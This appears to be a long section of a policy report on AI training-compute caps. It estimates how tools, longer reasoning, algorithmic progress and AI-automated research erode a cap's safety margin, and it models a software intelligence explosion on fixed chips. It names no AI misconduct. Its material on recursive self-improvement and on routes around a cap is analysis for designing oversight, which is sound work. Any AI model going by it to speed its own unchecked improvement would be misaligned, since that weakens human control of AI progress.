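The gains from tools, step-by-step reasoning and a checker don't multiply, because the three techniques correct many of the same mistakes. If they did, gains equivalent to 20, 9 and 26 times the training compute would combine to 4,680 times. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so with all three it would match a model trained with about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4. Nobody has ever got close to that level of performance from GPT-3.

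The techniques combine to some extent. One group in the 2023 survey fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific text, for a gain above 67 on mathematics tests. When the researchers also let it vote among many answers, the gain rose above 2,000. On broader science tests, the same combination gave only a little over 6. Davidson and colleagues concluded that nobody knew how much improvement the techniques could provide together. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a write-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extrapolate a trend from their data but found the data insufficient without new experiments on combinations.

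People who expect a ceiling say that a weak base model has little capability to draw out. Worked examples in the prompt did not help the smaller versions of GPT-3 much, and step-by-step reasoning usually helped large models more than small ones. Pachocki similarly thinks that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues supported this view in 2025 by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but with enough attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the models quicker to find answers they could already reach.

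However, other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning for much longer and reported that the trained model solved problems the base model failed however many attempts it had. Reinforcement learning also makes extra inference compute more useful. Before 2024, a model told to think for ten times as long mostly repeated itself. Models trained to reason can use the extra time, so the gains from longer thinking, which had run out, resumed. A limit on capability measured with one year's methods may therefore be too low the next year.

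Both camps are probably right, but about different quantities. With the model and methods fixed, returns diminish steeply. Each equal gain in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, and on tasks whose results nobody can check, the gains seem to stop. Over several years, developers find new ways to use inference compute, so returns continue to higher levels of compute. Companies' behaviour suggests that the diminishing returns are strong. If additions to a model could substitute indefinitely for a better base model, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had little reason to improve pretraining as fast as they did in 2026. A sceptic could answer that pretraining had become cheap to improve.

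### A range for e

Reinforcement learning should stay out of e if the cap covers all training. Its operations count towards C, and improvements in how well it works belong to a, the yearly progress in methods. The same goes for distillation, provided the rule counts synthetic data and the teacher. That leaves tools, scaffolds, longer reasoning, samples and teams, and for most of these the size of e depends on spending:

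| Increase in inference compute | e by Ord's rate | e by Jones's Hex rate | Factors of ten lost from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | 7 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 100 times | 22 | 50 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| 1,000 times | 100 | 350 | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| 10,000 times | 460 | 2,500 | 2.7 to 3.4 |

The last row is an extrapolation, and it probably applies only where a computer can check the answer. For broad work such as AI research, a defensible range for e is about 3 to 100, with 10 as a reasonable single estimate. The low end corresponds to adding a decent scaffold and a little more thinking time to a model that already reasons and uses tools, and the high end to a company willing to pay a thousand times the normal price. For tasks with an automatic check, such as finding a working exploit in software, e could reach 1,000. The margin therefore shrinks by 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude for most purposes,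 and perhaps 3 in the worst case. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the strongest permitted system would perform like a bare model trained with between 3 × 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

How much of e negotiators should subtract depends on how they estimate the onset compute. If they base the estimate on experience with models people already use, it includes today's scaffolds and thinking time, and they should subtract only what people will add later. If they base it on scaling laws for bare models, they should subtract all of e. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommended a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting at a level of ability below the one known to be dangerous.

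The range will also change over time. If the price of inference falls tenfold in a year, a user with a fixed budget can buy ten times as much inference, and at Ord's rate e grows 4.6-fold. Part of the price fall would come from better methods that let a smaller model do the same work. The formula already counts those in a, so the extra loss of margin would be less than 4.6-fold a year. The rest of the price fall would come from cheaper chips, which a training cap does not slow.

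## How fast better methods shrink the margin

Additions to a finished model use up part of the margin immediately, while better training methods use up more of it every year. These methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *a* each year, and central estimates of *a* range from about two to twenty. A tenfold margin would last 3.3 years at the low end of that range and nine months at the high end.

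### How researchers measure the rate

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they measure how much capability has grown, subtract the part that larger training runs explain, and attribute the rest to better methods and data. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that labour and capital do not explain.

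The older figure of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. Across hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.83 a year and about 22,000 over the whole period. But the models with the best methods also tended to have the most compute, so the two effects are hard to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite a later argument that correcting for this may cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. If that applies to the 22,000-fold total, the yearly rate falls to a little over twofold.

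Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from benchmark scores instead. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but shared a recipe, and they had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

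a = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around the sixfold figure is very wide, from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a rate of about fourfold a year, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. The estimate is higher when extra compute seems to help a model family less, because more of the overall progress is then attributed to methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. The sixfold figure depends on slopes from twelve models by one company, the newest from 2024. When Ho and colleagues tracked the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, they got about ninefold.

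MIRI's central expectation of twentyfold is for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. Distillation from a stronger model speeds up this kind of progress, and Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. Their lower figure is probably the better guide for a cap meant to prevent a capability no model has reached. MIRI's figure is more suitable if the cap is meant to stop more developers from reaching the present frontier.

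### Gains that need large training runs

All of these estimates assume that a new method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing a decade's improvements from small models, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale, compared with the 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold.

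They attribute most of the difference to methods that help more as runs grow. The main one is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which began to replace an older design called the LSTM in 2017. In their experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of prediction, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending those curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical 2023 budget, gives 352 times less. The second is the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which told developers to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. It adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6:

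352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

That gain is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about twentyfold in ten years, more slowly than hardware did.

A training run at the cap gets only the benefit that a method gives at that scale, so a lower cap can also reduce the benefit of better methods. Suppose a new method makes loss fall faster with compute, with a scaling exponent 1.1 times as large. Its advantage over the old method, measured in equivalent compute, then grows in proportion to C^0.1, where C is training compute. Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would reduce that advantage by a factor of 100^0.1, or about 1.6, on top of the hundredfold cut in compute itself.

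A cap could also slow progress in the methods. The compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so part of the measured improvement comes from using old ideas in ever larger runs, and a cap would end that. Some ideas also look useless in small runs and pay off only in large ones, so researchers working under a cap might never discover them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version:

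capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms add nothing once A exceeds T, so in this model a fixed cap eventually stops progress altogether.

There are good reasons not to rely on this. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, and the study covers no methods from after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also points out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs were getting larger. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, they would presumably look for methods that work best at that scale.

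Better data also helps small runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two hardly interacted, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting data matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. They also think the main benefit of newer recipes was to make very large runs possible, and a cap would remove most of that benefit.

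The correction for scale may be small if companies measure progress over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it should run the new methods at the old size of 10^25. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5. At that yearly rate, a tenfold margin would last 2.5 years instead of 1.9. The extra 0.6 years would be useful, but it would not make up for setting a cap with too little margin.

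Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with no run above 10^26 FLOP, which would be unlikely if better methods depended strongly on scale. Anthropic's disclosure gives his view some support, since its models surpassed Grok 4 with less than a fifth of the compute. This comparison is between two companies, so it doesn't give a yearly rate of improvement, but it suggests that 10^26 FLOP is already enough for the best current methods to work well. Scale-dependence therefore probably adds little protection to a cap at the frontier, though it could add more to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

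### The acceleration of 2026

The estimates above all use models from 2025 or earlier, and progress seems to have sped up since. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, leaving out its unreleased November model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that *a* rose sevenfold, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and OpenAI has not said how much it used for each model. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, attributes the steep line to a backlog. In its account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and could then apply the accumulated methods and unused compute in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition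 together. If the backlog explanation is right, the average over a longer period is a better guide. Loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), to 0.732 for the November 2026 model, or about 0.05 a year. This is a little over twice the earlier slope.

METR has also tried to explain why the break appears in OpenAI's loss but not in two capabilities indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. The note's format gets less review than METR's full reports. Because a cap is meant to limit what models can do, the indexes are more relevant than the loss, and they give less reason to raise a.

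A possible measurement error gives some support to Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer splits text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the curve would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger. But the error could not have produced the steep fall after February 2026, because the tokenizer changed two years earlier.

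Ord also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, while newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found about the same results for open models on code as on other text, which suggests the problem is minor. But those models came from other companies, and OpenAI's test text came from its own codebase. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact.

A rough check suggests that something besides general efficiency affected the numbers. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. If GPT-4.5 took ten times the compute, a fall of 0.028 is equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in compute. The November 2026 model's loss was 0.172 lower than GPT-4o's, which would be equivalent to more than a millionfold increase in two and a half years. Even if OpenAI's runs had grown fivefold a year, its methods would have had to improve more than fiftyfold a year, which seems too fast. GPT-4.5 may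 have been an inefficient run, or later training data may have resembled the test text more closely. By 杨's account, Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest loss the text allows, and that small falls near that minimum could bring large gains in ability. For now, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the safest reading, a modest one, that pretraining is still improving.

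Anthropic's series shows the same pattern, but less strongly. 机器之心 reports that the series ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to the August model, the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.238, or about 0.022 a year. By November it had fallen to 0.225, a rate of 0.052 a year, which is 2.4 times as fast. Three months is too short to establish a trend. Anthropic's loss did not change between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months apart, and later began falling again.

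The company's index score rose by 10.5 points over the same three months, equivalent to 42 points a year. METR's trend line for Anthropic's recent models rose by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the data quite well. How much of the gain is a one-off matters a great deal for a cap, because a jump reduces the margin once, while a steeper slope reduces it every year.

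nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread, argued in late 2026 that Anthropic's speed-up may be an old one arriving late. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the change at Anthropic could simply be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. This is plausible for the index, but it can't explain the fall in pretraining loss, which comes before reinforcement learning. The other common explanation is that AI now helps with the research. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing, Lorica reports.

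### Counting each gain once

A rate estimated from benchmark scores already includes much of the gain made after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of its four measures. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores also depend on the prompt, the scaffold and the amount of inference compute. Their sixfold rate therefore includes some gains that the margin formula counts in e.

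Suppose that, by this measure, methods improve sixfold a year for two years, or 36-fold in total. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If that move happened during the two years, everything else contributed a factor of 3.6, or about 1.9 a year. A negotiator who used the sixfold rate and then divided the margin by another ten for reasoning would count the same gain twice and make the margin look ten times smaller than it is.

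The opposite mistake is to take a rate from text prediction, such as the older threefold figure, and ignore post-training. Ivanov found that about half of the index gains among open models came at equal perplexity, which suggests that such a rate would leave out a lot of the gains. The simplest approach is to use a benchmark-based rate for a and include in e only the tools and thinking time beyond what the benchmark runs used.

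### How long a margin lasts

If a margin of R remains after subtracting e, and methods improve by a factor of a each year, it runs out after

t = log R / log a

years. Threefold is the older estimate and sixfold the central benchmark-based one. Twelvefold is a reasonable fast case, given the signs of acceleration in 2026.

| Improvement in methods per year | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
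|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 12 times | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |

How long the margin lasts depends on the logarithm of the rate, so large errors in the rate have moderate effects. Doubling the rate from sixfold to twelvefold a year shortens the margin's life by 28 per cent. The full range from Ho and colleagues is still too wide to plan with. At fiftyfold a year, a tenfold margin lasts seven months, and at a rate of one, meaning no improvement, it never runs out.

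The table also assumes a steady rate. Suppose instead that methods start out improving threefold per year, and that this rate doubles each year on a logarithmic scale, reaching ninefold after one year and eighty-one-fold after two. A tenfold margin then lasts 1.3 years instead of 2.1, and a hundredfold margin lasts 2.0 years instead of 4.2. Acceleration shortens a large margin more than a small one because progress has more time to speed up before the large margin runs out. Anyone who expects acceleration should therefore be wary of assuming that a cap ten times lower adds a few years to a safety plan.

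### A falling cap and limits on research

A fixed cap loses margin at the full rate of progress. If the law instead divides the cap by a factor s every year, the margin in factors of ten after t years is

M(t) = M(0) − t × log10(a / s)

The margin stays the same if s equals a, and grows if s is larger. Limits on research lower a instead. The next table starts from a tenfold margin and compares a fixed cap with one that falls threefold a year, each with and without research limits. Those limits halve the pace of progress on a logarithmic scale, so a sixfold rate becomes about 2.4-fold.

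| Rate without research limits | Fixed cap | Falling cap | Fixed cap and research limits | Falling cap and research limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2.1 years | does not run out | 4.2 years | does not run out |
| 6 times a year | 1.3 years | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | does not run out |
| 12 times a year | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 16 years |

Combining the cap with research limits works much better than either measure alone, because the cap only has to offset the progress that the research limits don't prevent.

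Regulators can't keep lowering the cap forever. If it starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls sixfold a year, it reaches 10^24, the cap MIRI proposes, after 2.6 years and 10^23 after 3.9. At 10^23, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could complete a run at the cap in under three months, so regulators would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips.

Setting the schedule is difficult too. If legislators fix it in advance, they have to guess the value of *a* for years ahead. A regulator could instead measure progress each year with Davidson's method, by training with the newest methods at the previous year's scale and comparing the result with the older methods' scaling curve. The test run would have to be close to the size of the cap, since Gundlach and colleagues found that important improvements can look minor in small runs. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, one test would cost about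 $140 million. Developers would also have a reason to keep their best methods out of the test, because a good result would lower the cap.

Limits on publishing are weaker than limits on research. Companies that keep their methods secret could substantially slow smaller developers' efforts to catch up, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), but smaller developers still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. Secrecy also doesn't slow the company that found the method. If methods improve sixfold a year at the leading company and 2.4-fold a year elsewhere, a tenfold margin lasts 1.3 years against the leader and 2.6 years against everyone else. Publishing limits would suit a cap meant mainly to keep dangerous models away from small or secret groups. They would also make it harder for outsiders to estimate how fast methods are improving.

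Limits on research slow the leader as well, if inspectors can enforce them. Small experiments need few chips, so the limits might fail without anyone noticing for a year or more. Lowering the cap on a schedule partly protects against that. If methods kept improving sixfold a year despite the research limits, a tenfold margin would run out after 1.3 years under a fixed cap and after 3.3 years under a cap that fell threefold a year.

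## Whether automated research could become self-improving under the cap

How long a safety margin lasts depends on how fast AI methods improve. Until recently, that speed depended on how many people worked on the methods and how many chips they had. If AI does the research, better methods also give a company better researchers, which then find more methods. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop makes AI progress accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, without requiring any training run above the cap.

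### Research that fits under the cap

Many of the experiments behind today's language models used very little compute compared with a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the training runs in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. A single run at the cap would use about 2.5 million times as much.

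Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which can perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year. If a company with that much compute used 64 per cent of it for capabilities research, as Larsen and Dean's example company does, it could run about 140 experiments a year at the full size of the cap, or 140,000 at a thousandth of it. Running AI researchers is inference, so it does not count towards the cap. Generating synthetic data does not count either, unless the rule explicitly covers it.

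In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute and safety work about 6 per cent, according to company figures published in September and reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If the company in the example above also gave 12 per cent of its research compute to AI-driven work, it would be using about 130,000 H100s for this. At a tenth of peak speed, those could run more than 100,000 copies of a model with 500 billion active parameters, though some of the chips would presumably run the experiments those copies design.

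Anthropic also estimated that Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it entirely alone. Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, then had Claude study how each kind of task gets done and a separate copy of Claude rate how automated it was. Claude's ratings of its own contribution are weak evidence, but the rise is probably too large to be all measurement error.

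### The explosion model

Let S be the software level, meaning how much AI research a fixed set of chips can do, and let E be all the research effort so far. A common model is

S = E^r

so that each doubling of cumulative effort doubles the software level r times. A low r means that new ideas get harder to find quickly.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The effort supplied each month is then proportional to S. Doubling S requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But the company has twice the research capacity to supply it. Each doubling therefore takes

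2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.3 and the third 4.8, and infinitely many doublings would take about 55 months in total. Physical limits would stop real software from improving long before that point, but the model reaches a thousandfold improvement after 38 months. With r = 0.7 and the same six-month start, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes 27 years. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

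The model can also show how long a safety margin lasts, assuming that doubling the software level halves the training compute needed for a given capability. The table starts when research is fully automated and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 29 months | 9 years |
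| 1.0 | the same | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 18 months | 29 months |
| 2.0 | 29% shorter | 14 months | 18 months |

A tenfold margin disappears in one to two and a half years whatever the value of r, because it takes too few doublings to use up for acceleration to matter much. With a lower cap, r matters far more. Cutting the cap by a factor of ten adds more than six years if r is 0.7, one year if it is 1.2, and about four months if it is 2.

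Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for a chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of about 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Nobody has a good direct measurement for language models.

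Davidson describes a common shortcut for estimating r, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* provides a rough figure for inputs. If research inputs grow fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, r is ln 6 / ln 4, or about 1.3. If methods improve threefold, r is 0.8. Neither result is reliable, because the spending includes serving customers and the number of researchers has surely grown more slowly. But they show that whether an explosion is possible depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed.

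In a November 2026 article, Davidson asks whether this shortcut overestimates r because some methods work better in large runs. A company that discovers such a method and then enlarges its runs will credit the whole gain to its researchers, even though part of it depended on the larger runs. During an explosion, the company's compute would be nearly fixed.

Even a modest correction can matter. In Davidson's invented example, holding run size fixed cuts the yearly gain from a factor of 3.3 to 2.5. That is a fall of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson thinks the true correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their runs grow little in between. With quarterly measurement, the correction in this example would be roughly 6 per cent, leaving r at about 1.1. The corrected r is the right one to use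 under a cap, because runs at the cap cannot grow.

### Whether experiments hold research back

The main objection to the model is that each idea for improving software has to be tested in experiments, which need chips. If AI labour cannot replace those experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) states the disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If the two start out equally important and labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, research effort grows 30-fold at an elasticity of 2, tenfold at 1, and not quite twofold at 0.5. If the elasticity is below 1, even infinite labour gives only a limited gain, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves,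 which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, only labour's share of r counts. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, uses a formula that gives labour a share of 0.55. With that share, an r estimated from a period when labour and compute grew together would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for an explosion on fixed chips. Applying this adjustment to estimates that already allow for fixed compute would count the limit on compute twice.

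Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, so a test on a near-frontier model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

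Neither number deserves much weight. They come from 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the version based on near-frontier experiments.

The version with the severe bottleneck has an awkward consequence for a cap. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford is

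research compute / compute of one frontier run

and a cap holds the bottom of this fraction down. The company in the earlier example can afford about 140 experiments a year at 10^26 FLOP. If the frontier had instead grown to 5 × 10^27, it could afford about three. Without a cap, frontier runs have been growing about as fast as companies' total compute, so the number of such experiments has stayed roughly level. Under a fixed cap it would grow with every new data centre. A cap on single runs could therefore loosen the very bottleneck that people rely on to prevent an explosion. Limiting the company's total research compute would not have this side effect.

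People who expect an explosion also reply that AI researchers would choose their experiments better and run smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a multiplier on the number of useful experiments. If a company can learn as much from runs a thousandth the size, it gets a thousand times as many. A constant multiplier speeds up research without removing the bottleneck, so it could sustain an explosion only if AI kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs.

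Research tasks that only people can do are another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Better technology makes AI labour cheaper and also shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. A cap would slow the automation of new tasks more than the fall in labour costs, because an AI that can take over a new kind of task may need a larger training run, while more efficient code for running existing models does not. Better training methods would still increase what a model trained at the cap can do.

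### How much compute new methods have taken

Barnett's study is the most direct evidence on whether limited compute would slow research. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and for each he added up the computation reported in the original paper. About half would still have been possible if each project's total had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The result was the same for a limit of eight H100s.

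Those limits are far stricter than any cap under discussion for single runs. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so a cap of 10^26 permits a run 50,000 times as large. The innovations still possible under them include the Transformer, to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the decade's efficiency gains. Vaswani and colleagues developed it on a machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that researchers could go on improving models even if the world's total compute stopped growing.

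Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work confirming that an idea worked at scale, so the research used more compute than they suggest. They also omit post-training and anything that closed companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would look for ideas they could test with little of it.

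The compute used per innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of innovations that needed almost none. Barnett calculates that if this growth continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP on single runs would then begin to interfere with ordinary experiments, while a cap of 10^26 FLOP would not affect most of them.

### What companies have observed

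The best evidence that the loop has started comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company between August and October 2026. They estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

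Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that earlier scores may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's models, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

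A near-doubling of benchmark progress does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, when AI could do little research. METR attributes faster progress to AI largely on the basis of evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR's conclusion still deserves some weight because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

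The 80 per cent figure also depends on how one treats research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy them more chips for experiments. Using Greenblatt's formula,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

he puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half. If compute grew in step with labour, labour would account for 55 per cent of their joint effect, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 is 44. For a cap on single runs it makes little difference who is right, because the cap restricts neither AI labour nor extra experiments. For a choice between that cap and a limit on research compute, Tadepalli's analysis favours the limit.

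If the overall rate of AI progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability grows through better methods and larger training runs. If the two used to contribute equally and run sizes keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, labour must speed up by the square of that, or ninefold. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because the easiest ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thinks about five times would be enough to double the rate of progress.

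The same arithmetic shows what a cap would have done. If methods and run size each used to contribute one unit of progress, the old total was two. AI's help doubles the total to four, with three units from methods and one from growing runs. Freezing run size removes one unit and leaves three, which is 1.5 times the old pace. If run size used to contribute only half as much as methods, the capped pace would be about 1.7 times the old one. A company with Anthropic's speed-up could therefore stop enlarging its runs and still progress faster than it did in 2025.

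Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help is very recent, or if it has mostly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The October figures are better evidence than a remark in an interview, and they suggest that Anthropic's speed-up may not be typical.

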